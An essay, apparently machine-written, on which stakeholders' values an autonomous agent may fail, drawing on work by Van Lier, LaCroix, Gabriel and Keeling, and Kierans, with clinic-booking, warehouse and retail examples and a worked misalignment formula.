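# When an autonomous agent may fail some stakeholders' values

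## What it means for an agent to fail a stakeholder, and why some failures are unavoidable

Value alignment is the problem of making an autonomous system act in accordance with human values. Such systems choose their own steps towards a goal, such as booking travel, sorting loan applications or driving a car. An agent's actions reach many people whose values conflict, so whatever it does will fall short of what someone's values require. Much of the research on alignment leaves this conflict out by considering only one person instructing one machine. Once it is included, we need to know whether such an agent can still be acceptable and, if so, which shortfalls people may have to put up with and who has the right to judge. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) examines these questions for robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory, but they also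 apply to much simpler software.

Suppose a clinic releases 20 appointments at eight each morning, and 40 patients want one. If they all book by hand and luck decides, each has a 50 per cent chance. Now one patient, Maria, uses an AI assistant that completes the booking form the instant it opens, so she gets an appointment every time. The other 39 compete for 19, and the chance for each falls to just under 49 per cent, a loss that nobody would notice. If ten patients have such assistants, the remaining 30 compete for ten appointments and each has one chance in three, though the clinic still sees 20 patients. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that users may rely on an assistant to outcompete people who lack one for opportunities, goods and public services. They add that developers are especially likely to put users ahead of everyone else where the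 harm is diffuse.

Maria is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. An organisation can be a principal too, and an agent can have several. The patients who book by hand are third parties. They gave the assistant no task, and most do not know it exists. Principals and third parties together are its stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests or values its actions affect.

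### Aligned with whom, in what, and how far

An agent is misaligned with a stakeholder to the extent that its actions differ from what that stakeholder's values require. The size of this gap can vary by stakeholder and by subject. Maria's assistant, for example, is almost perfectly aligned with her on appointments but badly aligned with a man who has been trying to get one for a week. It may also be careless with her medical records, and so fail her in that domain. Calling an agent "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying with whom, on what subject, and how closely.

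LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds a whole account of alignment on this relativity. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which concerns what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another, and separates three axes along which delegation to a machine can fail. On the objectives axis, the target that the system optimises differs from what people want of it. Maria's assistant looks for the earliest appointment, when what she needs is the right doctor. On the information axis, people cannot observe or check what the system does; she may never learn that it reserved three appointments and cancelled two of them at noon. The principals axis concerns whose goals the system serves when goals diverge. (LaCroix uses "principal" for anyone whose goals are at stake, including affected people who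 delegated nothing, so his third axis takes in third parties.)

Fixing a problem on one axis may not help on another. If the assistant had a perfect description of what Maria needs, and she had a full log of its actions, the patients who book by hand would be no better off. Problems on different axes can also make each other worse. LaCroix's example is software that directs police patrols. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from arrest records, which are a better record of where police have been than of where crime occurs. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software sends more patrols there. The residents live with the result and have the least access to the means of correcting it.

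Gabriel and Keeling sort failures by who gains and who loses among the agent, its user, its developer and society. They count an agent as misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one of these parties at another's expense, though they acknowledge that "disproportionately" still needs working out. The clinic is a case of the user against society. Other cases include a system that manipulates its user for the developer's benefit and one that restricts the user unduly for a collective goal such as national security. On their definition, a small or well-balanced loss is not misalignment. If any gap counts as misalignment, the loss is recorded before anyone decides whether it is tolerable. This second usage is safer for the people who lose, because a loss that somebody else has judged proportionate is still recorded as a loss, and they can still contest it.

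### Preferences, interests, claims and values

A stakeholder's "values" can mean several things, and an agent can fail one of them while satisfying the rest. One is a preference, which is what somebody wants or chooses. Suppose Tom, another patient, asks for a morning appointment and his assistant gets him one in the afternoon, on the same day and with the same doctor. Unless the later time leaves him worse off, the assistant has failed only his preference.

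An interest is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not they want it. Preferences are an unreliable guide to interests. Gabriel and Keeling note that people click on links that do them no good, and people who have had poor service all their lives may ask for very little. If an assistant learned from Tom's past bookings that he accepts six-week waits and kept accepting them for him, it would match his revealed preferences but fail his interest in timely treatment.

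A claim is a demand that others have reason to respect. Tom's wish for a morning appointment gives him no claim on the other patients, but he does have a claim that nobody take his place in the queue by falsely declaring an emergency. Such a claim can be violated without harming anyone's interests. Suppose another patient's assistant makes the false declaration and Tom is pushed down the list, but he then gets a cancelled appointment an hour earlier than his original place would have given him. He is better off and still has a grievance. Lange (2026) argues similarly in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour to users who come to rely on its assistant over months, and can breach these duties even when no user is harmed.

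Claims also differ in strength. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. That would be an odd rule for preferences, since wanting an appointment more intensely does not by itself give someone a stronger claim to it, though being sicker might.

Moral values, finally, are beliefs about what is right or good, for other people as well as for oneself. Tom's sister does not need a doctor, so the race between assistants does her no practical harm. But it offends her because she thinks a public clinic should see the sickest patients first. It is much less clear that this offence gives her any claim on the agent, since people also hold strong moral views about how their neighbours live. A tally of failures that mixed her disapproval with Tom's missed treatment would be of very little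 use to a developer.

### Why full alignment is out of reach

Van Lier and colleagues argue that no autonomous system can be fully aligned with moral values. They consider two routes to full alignment. One is to build machines that are themselves moral agents, able to tell right from wrong and choose accordingly. Nobody knows how to do this, and even if we could, an autonomous moral agent might arrive at values different from ours.

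The other route is to give the machine a framework of values, with rules for ranking them. Van Lier and colleagues gather four challenges to this approach from earlier work. Not everyone can take part in selecting the framework, so those who do may not represent every view. They then have to decide which values to include, and a short list leaves wide room for interpretation while a longer one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and the framework may not keep up. Finally, engineers may not manage to encode or teach all the background assumptions and exceptions that come with values.

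Current practice gives some support to the first two. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three leading methods: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training a model on human ratings of its answers, and training it against a written list of principles. It argues that where reasonable people disagree morally, none of these methods gives a controversial answer adequate evidence or political legitimacy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the related point that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied. It cites findings that in a substantial portion of the data where people label one of two answers as better, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. The labeller then has to use their own judgement, and a different labeller might have chosen differently.

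Van Lier and colleagues conclude from the four challenges that full alignment is impossible both in theory and in practice, but not all four support so strong a conclusion. Changing values and faulty encoding make some failure very likely over a long deployment, but monitoring and better engineering can reduce the failures they cause. Both problems would exist even if everybody agreed. The strict impossibility comes from conflict between stakeholders' values. Suppose Maria thinks the next appointment should go to whoever asked first, Tom's sister thinks it should go to the sickest patient, and the sickest patient asked last. No booking can satisfy both of them, however good the engineering.

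LaCroix adds that enlarging a group can never lengthen the list of values that all its members share, and shortens the list whenever a newcomer rejects something on it. As a rough illustration, suppose that nine people in ten accept each of ten specific rules of conduct, independently of one another. On average, one person then accepts nine of the rules, five people have about six in common, ten people have three or four, and twenty have about one. For fifty people the average is 0.05, so they will usually share none.

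People who share a religion or a profession tend to accept and reject the same rules, so their agreement is not independent in this way and their common list shrinks more slowly. LaCroix holds that for humanity as a whole the list is still effectively empty, apart from values such as justice and welfare that are too abstract to serve as a system's objective. That may go too far, since moral traditions with little else in common condemn assault, and a rule against injuring bystanders is specific enough to constrain a robot. But the shared rules are mostly prohibitions, and a booking assistant cannot use a prohibition on injury to decide who should get the last appointment. Designers can combine conflicting values by voting or averaging instead of looking for shared ones, but theorems on voting show limits on what any such procedure can achieve.

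The same reasoning leads LaCroix to propose what he calls a scaling hypothesis, that alignment becomes harder as a system becomes more general, is deployed more widely, and has more diverse stakeholders. Each of these changes adds situations the designers did not foresee or people who disagree, and large systems are also harder for outsiders to inspect. An assistant built for one clinic has one set of house rules to respect, but if it is deployed in a thousand clinics, some will prioritize by order of request and others by medical need. As a contrasting case, LaCroix gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which had a precise objective and few direct stakeholders.

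He presents the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem, and the evidence for it is illustrative so far. AlphaFold differs from a general-purpose chatbot in both the precision of its goal and the number of people it affects, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. The hypothesis concerns difficulty, not the severity of failures. A general system with millions of stakeholders might fail more people, in more ways, without failing any of them badly.

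### From an unavoidable loss to a permissible one

When values conflict, somebody must lose something, but that does not make any particular loss permissible. In the clinic, 20 of the 40 patients will go without an appointment whatever anyone does that morning, but which 20 depends on how the appointments are allocated. A lottery would give every patient an even chance. Ranking by medical need would make the sickest nearly certain of an appointment. The race between assistants makes ten patients certain of one because they own a piece of software. Under all three schemes 20 people miss out, so that fact is no reason to prefer the race.

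Whether a loss is unavoidable also depends on what one holds fixed, and many losses that people call unavoidable become unavoidable only once the agent is in use. If ten assistants are running and the form opens at eight, the other 30 patients have a one-in-three chance on average, and nothing they do can raise that average. But the clinic could replace the form with a lottery, and the developer could design the assistant not to handle clinic appointments, or not release it.

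Designers who accept that some loss will remain can either maximise alignment, by choosing whichever available design comes closest to the relevant values, or set a limit on what the agent may do to people and permit it only if it stays within that limit. Van Lier and colleagues favour setting a limit. They argue that maximising assumes a more closely aligned system is always more acceptable, whereas a very closely aligned system might still learn some intolerable behaviour. Suppose one assistant books the wrong time in one request out of 100, and another errs only once in 10,000, but its error is to cancel a stranger's operation to free the slot. The second makes a hundredth as many errors, but few people would allow a hospital to use it.

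*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent that optimises an incomplete description of one person's goals, and derives the conditions under which the harm to that person becomes arbitrarily large. In the booking case, the description might include waiting time but leave out privacy. If the assistant can then shorten the wait by handing over more of the patient's data, it has a reason to keep doing so for even the smallest gain in time. The paper covers only a single person and leaves combining several people's preferences for later work, so it understates the problem for an agent with many stakeholders.

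A defender of maximising can answer that the measure is at fault, and that weighting errors by severity may well move the assistant that cancels operations to second place. That answer works for ranking designs, but some design always ranks first, even when all the candidates are bad. Only a threshold allows the verdict that none of them may be used. The European Union's AI Act takes this kind of approach. Van Lier and colleagues report that it requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risk left after safety measures is acceptable, without fully settling how to judge this.

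If two designs both pass a threshold, the threshold alone gives no reason to choose the one that harms fewer people. Van Lier and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring developers to reduce a risk as far as reasonably possible. They would tolerate the remaining risk only if it was limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this to a playground, where the builder cannot stop children from falling but is expected to keep the drops low and the ground soft. At one point they describe acceptable misalignment simply as misalignment of "minimal consequence to society". That standard would be too weak by itself, since a small total loss can fall entirely on a few people, but in their fuller account they also ask who bears the risk.

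A company that doesn't want to pay for a fix can call the harm it leaves in place "tolerable misalignment", and it can defend any product by saying that no system pleases everyone. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes a related danger in the training of language models. The people who label one answer as better than another have wide and largely unexamined latitude to put one principle ahead of another, and the paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. Latitude to decide which failures are tolerable could create the same false sense.

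The suspicion is strongest when a failure isn't caused by a conflict between stakeholders. Gabriel and Keeling distinguish harms that benefit no one, such as when a system breaks and injures its user. If a bug makes Maria's assistant reserve an appointment that it neither uses nor releases, the clinic sees 19 patients instead of 20. Nobody gains from this, so disagreement about values doesn't excuse it.

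Whether a failure is unavoidable and whether it is acceptable are separate questions. Van Lier and colleagues say that inevitability alone does not make misalignment acceptable. If an assistant cannot book clinic appointments without crowding out people who book by hand, and the crowding out is unacceptable, then the assistant should not book them. Some avoidable failures may also be tolerable. For example, nobody would demand a year of engineering so that Tom can have his morning appointment.

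Showing that a failure is acceptable requires a separate argument, addressed to the people who lose out. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common targets for alignment, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. A patient who tries to book by hand and fails could accept that 20 people had to miss out and still ask why he was so much more likely than Maria to be one of them.

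The reply resolves the objection logically, but it does less to address incentives. The developer usually holds the evidence on both findings, what a fix would have cost and who lost how much without it, and the patients who book by hand cannot check either.

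## Deciding whose values count

A developer has to know who bears a loss before it can justify the loss to them, and if it thinks first of its customers, it will overlook some of these people. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts how the Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for HIV and AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and deaths of mothers rose sharply. Some critics blame the programme, because AIDS work paid far above the going rate and may have drawn doctors and other health workers out of primary care. If they are right, the programme harmed mothers and infants who were never its patients.

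The first step in judging an agent is to list its stakeholders and decide which of them have standing. A stakeholder has standing if whoever designs and runs the agent must consider that stakeholder's claims, even if other claims outweigh them in the end.

Suppose a company owns a warehouse where 60 workers pick goods from shelves that robots carry to them. The software that controls the robots also sets the pace of work and books the lorries. It learns to cut costs by raising the pace from 300 items an hour to 360 and by booking the lorries to arrive between two and four in the morning. The company saves £400,000 a year. The workers get sore backs, and the lorries wake 200 neighbours. A competitor can no longer match the company's prices, loses a contract and lays off 15 people.

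Agency law offers one ready-made list of stakeholders. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a standard statement that an agency relationship usually involves the agent, the principal and the third parties with whom the agent interacts. A designer who relied on this list alone would miss the neighbours and the competitor, because the software doesn't interact with either, though other branches of law deal with noise. Lists drawn up for AI can also be too coarse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists "society" beside users and developers, but in the warehouse example that group would include both the 200 people who lose sleep and every shopper who pays a little less.

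### Everyone whom the agent affects

Political philosophers face a similar difficulty when they ask who should take part in a democratic decision. One answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl formulated the best-known modern version in 1970 and applied it to governments. Fung and Gray describe later versions that cover companies, charities and even individuals.

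The principle includes all four parties in the warehouse case, but it is hard to limit the list to them. Whether the lorries will disturb the neighbours depends on whether they come at night, which has yet to be decided. To avoid this circularity, the list has to include everyone whom any available option might affect, and software that can send lorries down any road at any hour might affect the whole town. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) follows this reasoning to its conclusion. Fung and Gray report that he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

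Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, treats being affected as causal impact and finds the principle too blunt. An impact can be trivial, or give nobody reason to complain. Some of the narrower versions that Fung and Gray survey count only effects on important interests. These versions would count the neighbours' sleep, the workers' backs and the 15 jobs, but not a passer-by's dislike of the building's colour.

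Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, objects that having a large stake in a decision does not entitle someone to help make it. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot of money at stake, but nobody thinks they should help choose the winner. Job candidates do not sit on the selection committee either. In general, Miller says, people can demand that decision-makers give their interests due consideration, which is different from a right to take part.

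This is a serious objection to the all-affected principle as a rule about votes, but standing requires only the consideration that Miller grants. That consideration may be brief for the competitor. It has no claim to keep its customers, so it has no grievance against the software if it loses a contract to a cheaper rival, but it would have one if the software filled its order book with false bookings. A designer who had left the competitor off the list would probably not check for false bookings.

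The principle also leaves open how much each person's stake should weigh. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them with giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they like. Both methods first require a list of the people affected.

### Everyone who is subject to its decisions

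Miller thinks the all-subjected principle is generally a better guide to who should take part. It gives a say to the people a decision binds, typically those who must follow a law or face punishment. Such rules shape a person's whole life by opening some options and closing others, and having a say in making them gives some protection against domination.

In the warehouse, the workers are the clearest case, because the software sets their pace and the company disciplines anyone who falls behind. The neighbours and the competitor don't qualify, because nobody orders them to do anything. Strictly speaking, the owner doesn't qualify either, since it can change the software's instructions whenever it likes, but it is unlikely to be forgotten.

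The principle is narrower than the all-affected principle, but people disagree about how much narrower. *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) argues that a state's border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners have a right to take part in setting them. Goodin points out that states also make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply wherever the crime occurs, which would make nearly everyone subject to several governments. Miller replies that a hypothetical threat is not enough, and that subjection has to shape somebody's actual life. Suppose the warehouse has an automatic gate that turns away drivers with poor ratings. On a reading like Abizadeh's, every driver the gate might refuse is subject to it, whereas on Miller's only those who depend on the warehouse for their work are.

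This debate is about laws and does not settle how to treat physical machines. If a delivery robot blocks the pavement and a woman in a wheelchair has to go into the road, the robot has removed one of her options without issuing any rule. One could call that subjection, but the term would then cover much of what people mean by "affected".

Miller accepts that the principle can be too restrictive. If a residents' association sets out to plant trees and repaint buildings, he thinks everyone who lives there should have a say, even though the association coerces nobody. The warehouse's neighbours are in much the same position and have more to lose. A list that left them out because nobody gives them orders would be a poor basis for deciding whether to allow the night deliveries.

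He also observes that people who argue about who belongs in a decision often take for granted what the decision may cover. Sometimes it is better to change what it covers. The company could add 200 neighbours to its consultations, or it could spare them night lorries by stopping the software from booking anything between ten at night and six in the morning.

### Those with power, legitimacy and urgency

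In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), the business scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay attention to stakeholders based on three attributes: power to influence the firm, a legitimate relationship with it, and an urgent claim. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the more priority, or salience, they give it. According to the theory, a party in which they see none of the three is not a stakeholder.

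| Party | Everyone affected | Everyone subject | Power, legitimacy and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Counts | Drops out | High priority, with all three |
| Workers | Count | Count | High priority with a strong union, lower without one |
| Neighbours | Count | Drop out | Moderate priority if managers accept their complaint; otherwise they may drop out |
| Competitor | Counts if lost trade is an important interest | Drops out | Low priority, with some market power and little else |

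Some evidence supports the theory as a description of who gets heard. *An investigation of stakeholder prioritization and engagement* used data from 244 managers in Italy and the United States and found that power and legitimacy together most influenced how they ranked competing claims. *A Story of Marginalisation* cites earlier work in which managers relied mainly on power, then on urgency and legitimacy. The findings differ on how much legitimacy matters, but power is prominent in both.

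Power is still a poor basis for standing. Suppose the 60 workers join a union in March. They can now stop the warehouse, so they have much more power, but their backs hurt as much as they did in February. If standing depended on power, the same injury would have mattered less a month earlier. The company could also reduce what it owed its workers by replacing them with temporary staff on weekly contracts, who could easily lose their jobs for complaining. Standing should protect people from being weakened in this way, but basing it on power would reward the company for doing it.

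A plan that ignores a powerful party will probably fail, so a manager has a prudential reason to talk to the union. That reason is not a moral one, and it disappears if the union loses its power, for example by losing a strike. The other two attributes do not make the theory a sound moral test, because they also depend on what managers perceive. Derry (2012), in *Reclaiming Marginalized Stakeholders*, urges researchers to stop searching for who "really counts", because this lets managers' point of view define which stakeholders are legitimate.

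Fung and Gray suggest using the all-affected principle as a tripwire, which alerts us when a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. This almost reverses the ranking by power. In the warehouse, it would pick out the neighbours and any workers without a union. An alert does not prove that the agent wrongs them, but it shows where nobody else is likely to raise the alarm.

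The all-affected principle works best for deciding who has standing if it covers only important interests and promises only consideration. Being subject to the agent's decisions is a reason to give people more than consideration, such as a say in the agent's rules. Power helps to predict which people with standing the company will neglect.

### Stakeholders who need someone to speak for them

Some stakeholders cannot complain. Several of the neighbours are small children, who lose sleep like everyone else but cannot complain to the council themselves. Solvent from the robot workshop may seep into water that people will drink long after the warehouse has closed. The lights for the night lorries disturb the bats that hunt along a nearby canal. None of these stakeholders has any power over the company, and Dahl's version of the all-subjected principle covers only adults.

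Lost sleep harms a child whether or not she can argue about it. If people have standing because they have interests, it would be odd to require that they can also defend those interests. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer applies the same reasoning to animals and argues that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whatever the species. The main opposing view treats morality as a set of terms that rational people could agree to live by. This excludes animals because they cannot make or keep agreements, but infants cannot do so either. Peter Carruthers, who defends the contract view in *The Animals Issue* (1992), answers that no sharp line separates infants from adults, so a society that denied infants standing would endanger everyone. But this answer protects infants for the sake of other people, so it seems to miss why hurting an infant is wrong.

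It is also unclear whether future people should count. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th century*, says that democracy has a "presentist bias", since only people alive now can vote, though many decisions will burden later generations. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people several generations away, so leaving them out does not breach the principle. The best-known argument for this kind of view is that small changes now alter who meets whom and when they have children, and so eventually who exists. On this argument, if the company had disposed of its solvent properly, different people would be living by the canal in 200 years. Those who will drink the polluted water would never have been born, so the company has not made any of them worse off.

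One can reply that people's claim not to be poisoned doesn't depend on comparing their life with another they might have had. The argument is also weak over shorter periods, because many of the people who will drink the water in 30 years are alive today, including the children whom the lorries keep awake.

If future people count as stakeholders, somebody has to speak for them. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) describes a proposal by Arrhenius to give them "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Suppose one policy leads to 1,000 future people with 50 units of well-being each, and another to 100,000 different people with one unit each. If guardians vote in proportion to what the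 people they represent would gain, counting existence itself as a gain, the second policy wins by 100,000 to 50,000, although everyone under it has a life barely worth living. Guardians would not have this effect if, instead of voting, they presented evidence and arguments that decision-makers had to answer.

Choosing a guardian is harder than agreeing that one is needed. A child's parents know her best, but if her father works nights at the warehouse, he may put up with the lorries to keep his wages. An outsider has no such conflict but has never met the child. A conservation group might represent the bats but care more about the survival of the species than the suffering of any one animal. The company should not choose the guardian, because it would benefit from an undemanding one.

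Unlike adults who choose their own representatives, a bat or an unborn person cannot notice and replace a poor one, so other checks are needed. A proxy could state in advance what evidence would change its position, such as a count showing that the bats hunt as successfully under the lights as they did before. A second proxy with different loyalties could review the first one's reports. These measures expose careless or biased proxies, but they can't show how a bat experiences its life.

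The robots need a guardian only if they have interests. Bowman reports that Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg find that neither democratic principle excludes artificial systems as such. To be included, these systems would have to meet standards of both agency and patiency, which is roughly the capacity to be harmed or wronged, and it is uncertain whether any ever will.

### Values that may have no claim to satisfaction

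A person with standing may still hold values that nobody has reason to satisfy. Suppose 40 of the 60 workers dislike five colleagues from an ethnic minority and would enjoy watching the robots bring them all the heaviest shelves. If each of the 40 gains two units of satisfaction and each of the five loses ten, the total gain of 80 exceeds the total loss of 50. Software that maximised the workers' total satisfaction would therefore send the heaviest shelves to the five.

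The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi refused to count such gains. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He argues that utilitarians count other people's satisfaction out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help him hurt another. With these preferences excluded, the heavy shelves produce a loss of 50 and no gain.

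Ronald Dworkin draws a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, and external preferences, about what others get. He argues that counting external preferences gives some people more than their equal share of influence. Suppose the warehouse can afford either a bicycle shelter, which 25 cyclists want, or a heated break room, which the 20 people on the night shift want. Ten others would use neither but support the break room because they admire the night shift. If their preferences count, the break room wins 30 to 25 instead of losing 25 to 20, because the night shift is popular. The result would be the same if the ten supported the break room because they despised the cyclists.

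The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this is not double counting. Each of the 55 people has one vote, and ignoring the ten would leave them uncounted. Dworkin's filter also removes much that we value, such as a mother's wish that her child should sleep. It would also exclude Tom's sister's view that a public clinic should see the sickest patients first. That may be less of a loss than it seems, because she can still offer her view as an argument about what is fair. A good argument is no weaker if only she makes it, and the filter only stops her disapproval from adding weight to one side.

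Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) examines filters in general. An output filter blocks certain decisions whatever people want, as a constitutional right does. An input filter removes certain preferences before the rest are added up. Goodin defends input filters and argues that people partly apply them to themselves, because people who must defend their demands in public tend to drop those they would be ashamed to state. An agent that learns from private behaviour lacks this check. Few of the 40 workers would ask at a meeting for their colleagues to have the heavy shelves, but the software might infer that wish from how they rate their shifts.

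John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) argues that a society's basic rules must be justifiable to reasonable citizens, who are willing to live with others as equals on fair terms and accept that honest people can disagree about religion and the good life. The rules need not satisfy someone who rejects those terms. By this standard, a company could refuse a warehouse supervisor's demand that its software never send him instructions from a woman, without finding a reason he would accept. Rawls was writing about the constitution of a state, so applying his test to a warehouse extends it. The extension is more plausible for software that allocates housing or medical care.

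Jonathan Quong argues in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004) that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship but have no right to pursue aims that deny others their equal status. For example, a supervisor who wants women out of their jobs would keep his pay and sick leave, but he couldn't use his position to push them out.

### Who gets filtered out

Filters are dangerous when the people being criticised control them. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes envy and resentment, and workers may well resent an employer that saves £400,000 a year through a pace of work that hurts their backs. The company could classify their demand for a slower pace as antisocial and exclude it. Miller mentions another ground for refusing someone a part in a decision, "sinister interests", which are opposed to the interests of most of the group the person wants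 to join. If opposing the majority's interests were also enough to exclude a claim from consideration, every minority would risk having its claims ignored.

One defence is to judge a demand by what would satisfy it, rather than by how angry or unpopular the people making it are. A slower pace would satisfy the workers even if the owner lost nothing, whereas the 40 who want to see their colleagues struggle would not be satisfied if nobody struggled. Most protesters' demands would still count under this test, but some cases are hard. Someone who wants to abolish managers' bonuses on principle, even if no one else gets the money, is asking for another person's loss but may sincerely believe in equality.

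Output filters avoid the need to judge motives. A rule that the software must assign heavy shelves without regard to ethnicity protects the five workers whatever the other 40 feel. Dworkin relied on rights partly because personal and external preferences are so hard to separate in practice. But whoever writes such rules has to foresee the harm. If the software finds a way to make the five miserable that no rule covers, only an input filter will stop it from counting their colleagues' enjoyment as a reason to do so.

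Having no filter is not neutral either, since in the warehouse it leaves five people unprotected against the demands of 40. It seems best to rely mainly on published rules about outcomes, and to use input filters only for preferences that plainly aim to harm someone else. Even then, people whose demands are filtered out need to know this and be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

### Excluded and outweighed

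An excluded value adds nothing to the case for a decision, however many people hold it. If 4,000 workers wanted to see the five struggle, their wish would still count for nothing. An outweighed value counts in full but loses to something weightier. If the night lorries carry blood that a hospital needs by six in the morning, the deliveries may be right even though 200 people sleep badly.

The neighbours' sleep still matters after the decision. It gives the owner a reason to fit quieter reversing alarms, use the road with fewer houses and stop the deliveries if the hospital finds a daytime supplier. The company would have no reason to buy the alarms if it treated their sleep as excluded. The neighbours may also have a claim to compensation. The company owes the 40 workers nothing for the spectacle they missed, because it excluded their spite. If it treated the spite as merely outweighed, a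 large enough crowd could reverse the result.

A person whose value is excluded from the calculation still counts in it. Harsanyi says that someone who bears ill will towards others still belongs to the moral community, except for the part of his personality that harbours the ill will. Each of the 40 workers therefore keeps his claims to safety and fair treatment. The robots must stop before they hit him, and the software must give him the same breaks as everyone else. If he reports that a robot's brakes are failing, his warning deserves the same attention as one from any of the five.

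## Measuring how far an agent fails each stakeholder

Once a developer knows who its agent's stakeholders are, it has to find out how badly the agent serves each of them. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh et al., 2025) offers a formula for this, adapted from a model of public controversy that estimated how likely two randomly chosen people were to disagree about a topic. The formula measures conflict between goals instead of opinions, and the parties can be people, firms or machines.

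The model divides the parties' dealings into problem areas, such as buying groceries. In each area a party has at most one goal, and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a probability of conflict, which is 0 if the goals are fully compatible and 1 if they exclude each other. For n parties, the misalignment in one area is

M = [2 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ c(i, j) × √(w(i) × w(j))

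where c(i, j) is the probability that the goals of parties i and j conflict, w(i) and w(j) are their weights, and the sum runs over every pair. Since n parties form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, M is simply the average over pairs. The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, which keeps the score low when one party cares a lot about an area and the other hardly at all. The overall score is the plain average across areas.

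### A customer, a shop and its software

Kierans and colleagues apply the formula to a customer, a retailer and the software that recommends products in the retailer's app. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer wants profit (0.9) and the software maximises the value of each checkout (1.0). Every pair has a 0.1 probability of conflict. The formula gives 0.085, 0.089 and 0.095 for the three pairs, an average of 0.09.

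Late at night, the same customer looks at household goods. She wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the software still maximises the checkout.

| Pair | Probability of conflict | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and software | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Retailer and software | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

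The results add up to 1.27, and dividing by three gives 0.42. Averaging the two areas gives about 0.26 overall.

The customer's conflict with the software accounts for 0.70 of the 1.27, or 55 per cent. Another quarter comes from her conflict with the retailer, which would exist even without the software. The score of 0.42 therefore describes the tension among all three parties. Anyone judging the software needs the two figures that involve it, 0.70 for the customer and 0.25 for the retailer.

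### What an average hides

If seven more customers join who enjoy late-night bargains and whose goals conflict with nobody's, there are ten parties and 45 pairs, but the total is still 1.27, so the score falls to 0.03. With 97 such customers instead of seven, it falls to 0.0003. The first customer still ends up with clearance goods she didn't want, and her own score with the software is still 0.70.

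Suppose instead that the newcomers are just like her, so that 98 customers all want to avoid impulse buying and the software tempts every one of them into it. The customers agree with one another, so the 4,753 pairs of customers add nothing to the score. It is 0.02, about a twentieth of what it was when only one person was losing out. Kierans and colleagues say it is easy to add more parties and recalculate, but they do not do so for the shop. The low score makes sense for a measure of controversy, because a population in which nearly everyone agrees is not divided. But if it were used to measure an agent's failures, a company would score well if it treated all its customers equally badly.

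Their simulations follow the same pattern. When 1,000 parties each hold one of two incompatible goals, misalignment peaks at about one half if the groups are equal and falls as either group grows. By their formula, the score is only 0.02 when ten people are completely at odds with the other 990. The highest possible score also depends on the number of goals. In a large population, it is one half for two goals and three quarters for four, so a two-sided dispute would never exceed a regulator's limit of 0.6.

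Averaging across problem areas causes similar trouble. In the paper's other case, a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian in CARLA, a driving simulator. There are eight areas, one for each kind of event that a CARLA driving challenge penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light. Kierans and colleagues derived the car's weights from the penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. Avoiding a collision with the pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian, who gives none of the other areas more than 0.15. If the two conflict completely in every area, the collision alone scores 0.70, but the average over all eight is 0.21. Splitting the traffic rules into more areas would lower it further without making anyone safer. (Neither figure tells us how often such cars hit people, which takes crash statistics.)

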